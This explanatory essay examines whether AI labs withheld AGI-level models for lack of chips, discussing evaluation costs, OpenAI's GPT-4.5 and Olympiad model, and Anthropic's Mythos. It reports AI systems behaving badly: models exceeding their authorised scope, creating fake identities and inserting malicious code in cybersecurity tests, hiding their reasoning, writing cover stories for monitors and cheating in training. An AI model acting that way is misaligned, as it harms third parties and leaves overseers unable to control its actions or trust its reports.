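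They then made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Astra solved five conjectures in total, and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solution. The successful attempts cost only $47 to $1,384 each, and most of the money went on failures. All 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures failed. Astra solved two of the five in only one of three attempts each, so a tester who tried once would probably have missed them. Adamczewski and Bloom conclude that "spending more finds more", though they did not vary the budget systematically.

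By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs, which The Next Web reported were produced by an unreleased model. For $220,000, Epoch AI had therefore found fewer than a third of the solutions known two months later. This could be because OpenAI had a better model, spent more, or both.

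The test also misses some ability because it requires proofs in Lean. An OpenAI model had earlier settled another Erdős problem with an 18-page proof, and a later effort to write the result in Lean took 1.2 million lines. A model could find a correct argument but run out of money before finishing the Lean version.

### A thousand research runs

Testing for AGI would require many long tasks like these, in many fields. One piece of research by an unreleased version of Claude gives an idea of the cost.

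Anthropic reported in 2026 that an employee, Jarred Sumner, had asked this model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. The model did not solve it but improved a related result. The hypothesis says that certain points, called zeros, all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 per cent of them do, and the model raised that to 67.2 per cent. It wrote 31 million tokens over two sessions. The second session lasted a day and a half and used about 60 copies of the model working together.

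Parekh (2026), in *AI*, estimates that the run cost about $1,250, based on the $40 per million output tokens that the most expensive generally available models cost in November 2026. At the $125 per million that Anthropic charged for Claude Mythos Preview, the run would have cost about $3,900. He attributes all 31 million tokens to 36 hours of work, but Anthropic's total also includes the first session. Neither estimate includes the cost of the text the model read, and Anthropic has not said what the run cost.

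Repeating a run of this size 1,000 times would cost about $1.25 million at the lower price and $3.9 million at the higher one. Even if the model wrote all 31 million tokens in 36 hours, it averaged about 240 tokens a second, about the output of five streams, so most of the 60 copies must have spent much of their time waiting for programs to finish. The example cluster could do all 1,000 runs at once in 36 hours, using about 5,000 of its 35,000 streams.

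Suppose instead that the system needed 1,000 runs of this size to complete one task at the level of AGI. A test of 1,000 tasks would then cost $1.25 billion and occupy the whole example cluster for about 200 days, twice as long as the training run. A shortage of chips could prevent such a test. But a test of 30 tasks would take only about six days, and if the system did 30 research projects as well as skilled people, the lab would have strong evidence that it had something extraordinary.

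Labs also publish test results for models they are holding back. In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card describing large gains by Claude Mythos Preview on many benchmarks, but did not make the model generally available.

### Limits that more chips do not remove

A tester with unlimited chips would still need tasks that are hard enough. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it, and estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It fits a curve to the model's success rate against task length and finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent. If the model completes most of the longest tasks, that point lies beyond the lengths tested.

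Leading models are now reaching the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably measure. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. In May 2026, when METR added its result for Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it also added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Uncertainty was large even below that limit. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 as about 4.9 hours, with a range of 2.7 to 10.4. Results also now depend more on the choice of statistical method. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) says that correcting one mistake lowered the results for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

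To solve this, METR needs longer tasks, as it acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Running the same tasks more often would not work. METR usually pays skilled professionals to do each task so that it knows how long the task takes, which makes longer tasks more expensive. One human attempt at each of 100 month-long tasks, at 160 hours per task and $90 an hour, would cost $1.44 million, more than the 1,000 research runs would cost at the lower price.

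Testing a model on long tasks also takes time. One of Astra's successful attempts at an Erdős problem took 84 hours. More chips let a lab run more attempts at once, but they do little to shorten an attempt in which each step depends on the last. METR says the roughly 1,000 runs in one of its evaluations should take about a day, but the process usually takes at least one or two weeks because the software breaks, some tasks need fixing, and people have to check whether the model cheated.

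Someone also has to mark the answers. The Lean software does this for mathematics, but most of the work that AGI would have to do has no equivalent. Even in mathematics, the First Proof project, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe, needed thirty expert referees to judge 39 proofs written in ordinary language. The referees would have to repeat the work for every new system. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a lab could have excellent scores on them and still not know whether its system was AGI. METR has also found that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when software scores it.

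Models may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. Parekh relays an Axios report in which insiders at OpenAI and Anthropic said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a cover story for the people monitoring them. This is a second-hand account of anonymous claims, and it concerns what models reveal about their reasoning more than how well they do on tests. If the claims are true, repeating the same test would give the lab more data that is just as doubtful.

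### Abilities that nobody has brought out

A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Bringing it out is called elicitation, and it can involve better prompts, better tools or further training.

Sumner's experiment shows how easily a tester could give up too soon. In the first session, Claude tried 650 ideas and none worked. Sumner, who is not a mathematician, told it to try again, and after that he mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going". Anthropic says this seems to have helped the model overcome its doubt that it could make progress. Nobody ran the second session without the encouragement, so the extra attempts and tokens may have mattered more.

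The software around a model can matter just as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a newer benchmark in which the model must work out how to complete unfamiliar game-like environments. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. A tester who had only the first score would have badly underestimated what the model could do with better software.

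Outside testers often lack both the time and the budget to look for such gains. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes giving models four attempts at each problem in a separate collection of open mathematical problems, with a limit of one million output tokens per attempt. Claude's work on the zeros used 31 times as much. When Epoch AI launched the collection in July 2026, it said it still hoped to try the techniques behind recent AI discoveries.

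Once a model is released, millions of people try prompts and tools that its developer never thought of. Only the lab's staff and perhaps a few outside testers can try an unreleased model, so its abilities could go unnoticed for longer.

The claim that a lab cannot yet test a model is strongest when the model has finished pretraining but has had little reinforcement learning. The lab can use little compute to measure the model's log-perplexity, which is how badly it predicts text or code it has not seen, and OpenAI has given figures of this kind. But the lab cannot tell from log-perplexity whether the model could run a month-long project after further training. To find out, it may need to do that training. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the compute needed for evaluation probably rises with the compute needed for reinforcement learning, since both require the model to produce a lot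 of output. A lab short of chips might have to delay the work for months.

It is debatable whether the lab would have AGI at all in that case. If a better prompt alone brings out an ability, it is fair to say the model already had it. If the ability appears only after months of reinforcement learning, the training probably created part of it, and the system was unfinished before then. The o3 preview falls in between, because OpenAI had trained it on puzzles from the benchmark and then let it attempt each one 1,024 times.

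Before paying for all of the training, a lab can train the model on a small set of tasks and see how quickly it improves. If the early results suggested AGI, the lab would have an excellent reason to take chips from other projects to finish the training.

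## OpenAI in 2025 and the better models it said it could not serve

In August 2025, a week after OpenAI launched GPT-5, Altman told reporters that the company had better models but lacked the capacity to offer them. Believers in the rumour can point to nothing closer to an admission.

### A dinner in San Francisco

OpenAI invited ten reporters to dinner at a restaurant on 14 August. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* reports that Altman came with Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, and Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. Everything they said before dessert was on the record, which is unusual for a technology company's chief executive. Platformer described the evening as damage control. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o, the previous standard model, from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, and users had complained more than at any time in the company's history.

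Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, quotes Altman as saying, "We have better models, and we just can't offer them ..." Roytburg credits The Verge, a technology news site, with other quotations from the dinner, so this one may have come from there too.

Other reporters chose different remarks. Windows Central's *Sam Altman says GPT‑5 rollout was botched*, also drawing on The Verge, quotes Altman as saying "We're out of GPUs". Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025) does not include the remark about better models, but reports that use of OpenAI's API, which lets developers run its models in their own software, had doubled in 48 hours and that capacity was now limiting it. Platformer reports that API revenue doubled, rather than traffic. The restaurant was loud and Platformer's reporter relied partly on handwritten notes, so the exact words are a little uncertain.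 The reports agree that OpenAI was growing quickly, and most mention a shortage of chips.

Altman did not name the better models or explain what they were better at. He did not call any of them AGI in these accounts, although a week earlier he had described GPT-5 itself as "very A.G.I.-like", according to *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025). At the dinner he also said that models had "already saturated the chat use case" and would not get much better at it, so the unreleased models were presumably better at harder work, such as programming or mathematics.

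A better model could have been a larger one, an experimental one good at a single subject, or GPT-5 set to reason for longer. A lab that never stops training will nearly always have something better than its current product. For example, OpenAI showed o3 to the public four months before releasing it.

### Where the chips were going

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August, and API traffic roughly doubled within 24 hours, according to The Stack. ChatGPT users were also making requests that needed more compute. On 10 August Altman wrote that the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1 per cent to 7 per cent among free users, and from 7 to 24 per cent among subscribers to Plus, the $20-a-month plan.

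A rise like this can take up a lot of chips even if the number of customers stays the same. Suppose someone who uses a reasoning model needs ten times as many tokens a day as someone who doesn't. The average Plus subscriber would then need nearly twice as much compute as before, and the average free user about 50 per cent more. The factor of ten is only an illustration, and many people who use reasoning do not use it for every question.

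OpenAI had caused part of this increase by including a router in GPT-5. The router is software that decides whether a question needs a reasoning model. Users previously had to choose one from a menu, and Willison (2025) took the figures as a sign of how few people had ever done so. OpenAI was using scarce chips to give better answers to many people, some of whom paid nothing.

Altman's post of 10 August also promised an explanation of the coming trade-offs. Dataconomy's *OpenAI now gives all GPT-5 users more reasoning power* (2025) quotes his examples, which included ChatGPT against the API and "research vs product". By 12 August he had published an order of priority:

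1. Paying ChatGPT users would get more total use than they had before GPT-5.
2. OpenAI would meet API demand up to the capacity it had already allocated and promised to customers.
3. It would improve the quality of the free version of ChatGPT.
4. It would then serve new API demand.

Altman estimated that OpenAI could support about 30 per cent more API use, a small margin for a service whose traffic had just doubled. He expected the company to roughly double its computing fleet over the next five months.

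The list omits research, although Altman had named it as one side of a trade-off two days earlier, so it doesn't show whether researchers lost any chips to customers. It also doesn't include a new, more expensive model. Altman's remark at the dinner makes sense given this list, because OpenAI had already promised the available chips to people who wanted more of GPT-5.

"We can't offer them" could describe models that used twice as much compute per answer as GPT-5 just as well as models that used 100 times as much. If OpenAI had replaced GPT-5 with a model that used twice as much, it would have needed about twice as many chips to serve the same customers, and it did not expect to have them until January 2026.

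But OpenAI could have sold a better model to a small number of customers at a high price, as it had done six months earlier.

### The rise and withdrawal of GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 is the clearest case of a model that a shortage of compute kept from most customers. OpenAI released it as a research preview on 27 February 2025. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) described it as the company's "largest and best model for chat yet". Subscribers to ChatGPT's $200-a-month Pro plan got it on the first day. Plus and Team subscribers had to wait until the following week, and companies and universities until the week after.

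Altman said the delay was because OpenAI had run out of GPUs. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of GPT-4.5, a ‘Different Kind of Intelligence’*, he expected to add tens of thousands the next week and then widen access. This is how a compute shortage should look from outside, since the customers who paid most got access first and new chips ended the wait. The shortage delayed most subscribers by only a week or two.

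Developers could use GPT-4.5 from the first day, but at a very high price. The Decoder's *OpenAI's expensive GPT-4.5 might vanish from the API* compared GPT-4.5's prices with those of GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The table adds GPT-4.1, a cheaper model that OpenAI released in April 2025, and the scores from its announcement, *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*.

| | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o1 | GPT-4.1 |
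|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens read | $75 | $2.50 | $15 | $2 |
| Price per million tokens written | $150 | $10 | $60 | $8 |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 69.5% | 46.0% | 75.7% | 66.3% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 36.7% | 13.1% | 74.3% | 48.1% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 38.0% | 33.2% | 41.0% | 54.6% |
| Value of freelance programming jobs completed (SWE-Lancer) | $186,000 | $163,000 | $160,000 | $176,000 |
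| Difficult instructions (OpenAI's internal test) | 54.0% | 29.2% | 51.3% | 49.1% |

At $150 per million tokens, generating 50 tokens a second costs $27 an hour. That is three times the price of GPT-6 Astra, a far more capable model that OpenAI released a year and a half later.

GPT-4.5 was the most expensive of these models but not the best overall. It was the most accurate on short factual questions, answering 62.5 per cent correctly on the SimpleQA test, compared with 47 per cent for o1. But o1 scored twice as high in competition mathematics. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, said o1 was better than GPT-4.5 on most problems (Axios, *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind*, 2025). OpenAI wrote in its technical paper that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model", but deleted the line within hours, according to Fortune (2025).

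A lab can use a great deal of compute to train a larger model and then get better results from a smaller one by training it to reason. The larger model would be hard to offer, and some of the lab's cheaper products would still beat it. This matters for the rumour because people often assume that a model too expensive to serve must be extraordinary.

At launch, OpenAI called GPT-4.5 "very large and compute-intensive" and said it might not keep the model in the API, as it had to balance supporting current abilities with building future models. In April it announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from the API on 14 July 2025, because GPT-4.1 performed as well or better on many important tasks at much lower cost and latency. GPT-4.1 cost about a nineteenth as much per output token.

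OpenAI stopped offering GPT-4.5 to developers partly because it was short of compute and partly for commercial reasons. With many more chips, it might have kept the model available for developers who preferred it, since GPT-4.5 still led GPT-4.1 on three of the table's five tests. But most developers would have had little reason to pay for it. Serving a large model to few customers is also inefficient, because small batches leave its many chips idle much of the time.

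OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from its API exactly a month before the dinner. It is unlikely to be one of the better models Altman had in mind, because GPT-5 had overtaken it in most areas. According to OpenAI, GPT-5 scored 74.9 per cent on the software repair test, nearly twice GPT-4.5's score. But the case of GPT-4.5 shows that OpenAI could say it lacked the capacity for a model that was nowhere near AGI.

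### The Olympiad model

A more likely candidate is an experimental reasoning model that Alexander Wei, an OpenAI researcher, had announced on 19 July 2025. He said it had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. It scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Like the contestants, the model had two sessions of four and a half hours. It worked without tools or internet access and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI had three former medallists mark the proofs, rather than the Olympiad's own markers.

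Wei wrote that OpenAI would release GPT-5 soon but that the Olympiad model was separate research. The company did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. Altman also called the model experimental and said its new research techniques would go into future models. On their account, the model was unfinished, and neither of them gave a shortage of chips as the reason for the delay.

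It was probably also expensive to run. Noam Brown, the OpenAI researcher who had played down the rumours that January, said it could think for hours. One stream writing 50 tokens a second for nine hours would produce about 1.6 million tokens, which would cost about $240 at GPT-4.5's price. OpenAI has not said how many streams the model used, but with 1,000 of them, one exam would have cost about $240,000. A lab can afford that for a demonstration, but it can't afford to run a model that way for subscribers who pay $20 a month.

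Google DeepMind had a model with the same score on the same problems, and the Olympiad's markers confirmed its result. On 1 August, within two weeks of the contest, Google began offering a faster, cheaper version to subscribers on its most expensive plan and gave the original to a small group of mathematicians. The original was impractical to sell because, Google explained, it took hours to work through difficult problems. By Google's own tests, the faster version reached only bronze-medal standard.

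The Olympiad model fits Altman's remark well. It existed at the time, it was better than GPT-5 at difficult mathematics, and OpenAI could not easily have offered it to hundreds of millions of people. It would not count as AGI on this evidence, because a mathematics contest tests a small part of what skilled people do. But Altman never said it was one of the models he meant, and he spoke of "models" in the plural.

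### What OpenAI released next

If OpenAI had much better models in August 2025, some of that ability should have reached customers later, as chips arrived and the models became cheaper to run. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score, is a rough way to check this.

| Model | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 153.8 |
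| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 154.7 |

Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. Four months of ordinary progress would therefore add about five points, and GPT-5.2 Pro added 4.7. The Pro version, which spends more compute on each answer, scored less than a point higher than the standard version.

These scores are what one would expect if OpenAI's better models were one step ahead of GPT-5. GPT-5.2 also arrived five months after the Olympiad, which fits what Wei and Altman had said about when their new techniques would reach customers. Outsiders can't tell whether GPT-5.2 used those techniques or was developed from any model that existed at the time of the dinner.

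The check is much better at ruling out a moderately expensive AGI than a very expensive one. With twice as many chips by January, OpenAI could have served a system twice as expensive as GPT-5, or sold its best customers a system ten times as expensive. A system 100 times too expensive to sell would still have been too expensive in December. If costs fell tenfold a year, it would not have become affordable until August 2027.

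Even so, a very expensive AGI should have had some effect on the products. OpenAI could have used it to produce training material for cheaper models or to help researchers improve them. Either would probably have pushed the released models above the trend, but they stayed on it. Four months may have been too short for the effect to appear, and a single index can miss progress in areas that its benchmarks don't cover. Altman's "not quite" of August 2026 is better evidence, because if it was true, none of the models he had a year earlier met his own standard either.

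### Whether Altman was changing the subject

Altman had good reasons to talk about something other than GPT-5 that week. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of OpenAI, called it a "major letdown". Tangermann wrote in *After Disastrous GPT-5, Sam Altman Pivots to Hyping Up GPT-6* that Altman's talk of future models was easy to see as an attempt to change the subject. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shifts focus to GPT-6* took a similar view. Both articles were about Altman's promises for GPT-6, but the objection applies equally to unnamed models that nobody could test.

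Altman also needed to raise money, and he said at the dinner that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centres. A company with better products waiting for more chips is a more attractive investment than one that has run out of good ideas. Marcus was arguing that GPT-5 had shown that scaling alone would not lead to AGI. Lightcap answered in Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) that "our scaling laws still hold", meaning that more compute still predictably produced better models. Altman's remark about having better models supported the same case, but he gave no result that anyone could check.

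Altman had been complaining about the shortage itself for years, so it is hard to explain as an excuse for GPT-5. In a blog post covered by Fortune (2023), Raza Habib, the head of an AI company, said that Altman had blamed a lack of GPUs for delays to OpenAI's plans. In a question-and-answer session on Reddit in autumn 2024, Altman was asked why new models were taking so long. He answered that the models had become complex and that OpenAI faced hard decisions about how to allocate its compute, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO*. Shortly before GPT-5 came out, he warned users to expect "capacity crunches", according to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT 5 Update Rollout Could Cause 'Probable Hiccups And Capacity Crunches'*.

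OpenAI had also acted like a company short of chips. It staggered the launch of GPT-4.5 and later stopped selling it to developers, some of whom had built products on it. Its complaints about capacity continued after the criticism of GPT-5 had died down. In October 2025 Altman said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay* that it was "brutally difficult" to have enough infrastructure to meet demand.

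None of this shows how good the unreleased models were. Evidence for the compute shortage spans several years and includes OpenAI's own decisions, but the only evidence for the better models is the Olympiad result and one sentence from Altman, who had a reason to say it. His claim was modest enough that it was probably true. If he was exaggerating, there is even less reason to believe in a hidden AGI, since he never called the models AGI.

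## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra, two models held back in 2026

Altman said in August 2025 that OpenAI had better models it could not offer, but he never named them. Two models held back in 2026 are known by name. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but gave it only to selected organisations, saying it was too dangerous to release. Some outsiders suspected that the real reason was a shortage of chips. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and then shelved it, also for safety reasons, according to news reports.

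### Project Glasswing

Fortune (2026) revealed in March that Mythos existed, after a data leak. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and said it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release safely to the public. According to Nolan (2026), the company wanted to give defenders more time to secure their systems.

Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. *Claude Project Glasswing* names twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and Anthropic itself. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Participants were to use the model to find flaws in their own systems before attackers did. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers.

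Partners paid $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage credits. The announcement doesn't say what the model cost Anthropic to run. If partners had spent all the credits on written tokens, they would have received 800 billion. The example cluster, running 35,000 streams at 50 tokens a second, could write that many in a little over five days. Glasswing was therefore a small load for a large lab, though a public release might have been a very large one.

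Despite the restrictions, a small group of people gained access to Claude Mythos Preview without permission on the day of the announcement, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic investigated and said the breach had not spread beyond an outside vendor's systems.

### The case for a compute shortage

A week after the announcement, Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asked whether the talk of danger was "a cover story for a lack of compute". The newsletter had no inside information. *Anthropic Warns Its New AI Could Enable ‘Weapons We Can’t Even Envision’* (Small, 2026) reported that other critics called the warnings a marketing ploy.

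The suspicion was reasonable, because Big Technology placed Mythos in a new class of larger models, and Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token as Anthropic's publicly available Opus models. If those prices reflect the compute each model needs, and customers moved a fifth of their Opus tokens to Mythos, that fifth alone would need as much compute as all the Opus tokens had needed before. Anthropic would then need 80 per cent more chips to serve the same number of tokens.

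Anthropic probably didn't have enough computing capacity to serve Claude Mythos Preview widely. Its annualised revenue had more than tripled since the end of 2025, to over $30 billion, and it had just signed a deal with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of capacity. Anthropic also had a motive to talk about danger instead, because a model sounds more impressive if it is too dangerous to release than if it is too expensive to serve.

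However, a chip shortage doesn't explain how Anthropic chose its users. A company can ration chips through high prices and usage limits, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. Anthropic could have offered Mythos Preview at $125 to anyone who would pay and capped each customer's usage. Instead, it picked organisations responsible for important software and gave them free credits.

### The same model with and without safeguards

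On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public as Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 had the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released the same day to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Fable 5 has additional safeguards that send certain requests for help with hacking, biology or chemistry to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. They do the same with some requests that could help a rival distil Fable 5.

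Prices also fell. The table uses figures from Anthropic, including its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and from Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

| Model | Release in 2026 | Price per million tokens read / written | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | $25 / $125 | About 50 organisations |
| Fable 5 | June | $10 / $50 | The public |
| Fable 5.1 | September | $10 / $50 | The public |
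| Mythos 5.2 | November | $8 / $40 | Vetted security teams and life scientists |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the best evidence on whether compute was the reason for holding models back. They share an underlying model, so each token should take roughly the same compute. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to everyone but kept Mythos 5 for vetted users, so a shortage of chips cannot explain that restriction. By November, Mythos 5.2 was cheaper than the publicly available GPT-6 Astra, but users still had to apply to Anthropic for access.

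April is harder to judge because a public release may have come to require far fewer chips in the same weeks that Anthropic was working on the safeguards. The price of a Mythos-class model fell by 60 per cent between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, perhaps because Anthropic made the model cheaper to run, obtained better chips or accepted a smaller profit. Moving a fifth of customers' tokens to the new model would require 80 per cent more chips at five times the price of Opus, but only 20 per cent more at twice the price.

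The problem may be smaller than these sums imply, because a better model can need fewer tokens to finish a task. Dianne Penn, a product executive at Anthropic, told Axios that customers would get a "lower overall cost per task" from Fable 5 despite its higher price. If that was already true of Mythos Preview, a public release would have needed fewer extra chips than the model's price implied.

### How dangerous the model was

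Much of the evidence that Mythos is dangerous comes from Anthropic, which had a stake in the conclusion. For example, in Anthropic's tests, Mythos needed only 31 minutes to write a working attack on a known flaw in the core of Windows. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, cybersecurity experts agreed that the model's abilities mattered, but some doubted the most alarming claims. The US Treasury and the Federal Reserve reportedly warned large banks about Mythos, although officials may have relied partly on what Anthropic told them.

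The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, provided more independent evidence. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported in August that the institute had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cybersecurity tests. These included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the activity, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two actions.

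These tests support Anthropic's decision only indirectly. They involved Mythos 5, not the Preview, and they showed a model exceeding its instructions, whereas Anthropic's main stated fear in April was that people would use the Preview to attack others. Still, a model that tries on its own initiative to insert malicious code into other people's software would probably be useful to a criminal who wanted that done.

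### What the delay cost Anthropic

Amodei gave his account of the delay on 21 October, in a post defending Anthropic's safety record against a critic. He said Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking (as reported in Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," Amodei wrote.

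Some evidence supports a lead of that size. When Fable 5 came out in June, Anthropic said it beat competing models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on every benchmark. If so, Anthropic was still ahead four months after it first had such a model. But Amodei's four months include time Anthropic would have spent on testing anyway, and OpenAI took just as long with o3.

The delay also cost Anthropic less if it was short of chips, because it could use the same chips to serve Opus to paying customers. Amodei repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it has to give something up, sometimes does not, and sometimes has no real choice. If Anthropic could not have served many Mythos customers,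 it had less of a choice than Amodei's post suggests.

Danger best explains why Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to vetted organisations, while the cost of running the model may help explain its high price. Even with twice as many chips in April, Anthropic would probably still have restricted the model without new safeguards, as it later restricted Mythos 5. If it had had the safeguards but too few chips, it might have sold the model at $125 with tight limits or made the public wait.

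Even if Anthropic held Mythos Preview back only because it lacked compute, the model would be a poor example of hidden AGI. Anthropic described it as its most capable model yet for coding and agentic tasks, which is a much smaller claim than AGI. The company also published the test results, let dozens of other organisations use the model, and sold a version to the public two months later.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

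Before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI had slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a critical level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Altman as saying the company had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 1 September it would soon release the model broadly, apart from its strongest hacking abilities.

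OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had dropped the plan because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). A model with this fault might be asked to repair one program and also change another that nobody had mentioned.

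OpenAI could not have solved this problem by vetting customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Vetting helps prevent misuse, but it helps much less when the model may do something its user never asked for.

A shortage of chips probably does not explain why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI was already serving GPT-6 Astra, and it could have moved customers to the new version without extra chips if the two needed similar amounts of compute. The small change in version number suggests that they did, but does not prove it. If GPT-6.1 Astra needed far more compute, OpenAI could have sold it at a high price to a few customers, as it had with GPT-4.5.

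The reported reason, a failed safety test, is also unlikely to be a cover story for a compute shortage, because it was embarrassing for OpenAI. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would probably rather hear that demand had outgrown its data centres than that its new flagship model did not stay within its limits.

OpenAI could still get some value from GPT-6.1 Astra by taking the base model, the version that existed after pretraining, and putting it through different reinforcement learning. The reported fault was in the model's behaviour, which training after pretraining strongly affects. The distinction between an unsafe model and an unfinished one is not very useful here, because more training might have solved both problems.

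### A model Anthropic did not plan to sell

A lab may also keep a model private because it never intended to release it. In August 2026, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" in a report on the risks from its systems. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Model 2 was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them.

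Anthropic's staff used both Mythos 5 and Model 2 heavily for coding, agentic work and producing data. So the company had a model better than any it sold and enough compute for staff to use it, but no plan to offer it to customers. An outsider who heard only that Anthropic had a stronger secret model might have imagined a far more dramatic advance.

### The Axios report of November 2026

On 24 November 2026, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The article drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. People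 at both companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

Mills pointed to the unreleased models' results in mathematics as public evidence of their power. She also wrote that internal models did not yet far surpass human intellect in virtually every field. That is a higher bar than most definitions of AGI, so her report does not rule out that one of the companies had AGI by a less demanding definition.

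An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so harmed its own interests. In these replies, neither company disputed that it had stronger models than it was selling.

The employees were worried about safety. They said researchers had not found a way to control the most advanced models, which had become better at cheating in training and at hiding their reasoning. Summaries of the report by Business Today and Daily Sabah list the same concerns and do not mention a shortage of chips. The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't judge how much each one knew. But some also feared that executives would put profit before safety, and people with that complaint have little reason to invent a safety excuse for their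 employer.

A rumour also circulated in June 2026 that Google was withholding a model because it cost too much to run. It is unconfirmed and deserves little weight. If true, it would be a clearer case of a model being withheld because of compute than either Mythos Preview or GPT-6.1 Astra. As with GPT-4.5, a high running cost would not show that the model was AGI.

### Anthropic's hold on new releases

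Six days after Mills's report, Amodei confirmed in writing that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models", according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The pause was to last until Anthropic had improved its misuse classifiers, the software that detects dangerous requests. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

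Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also reports this and says pretraining moved from November to January. Amodei said the delay was a precaution and that no security incident had caused it. CyberScoop describes the release delay as lasting six weeks, but that figure seems to belong to the separate decision to delay pretraining.

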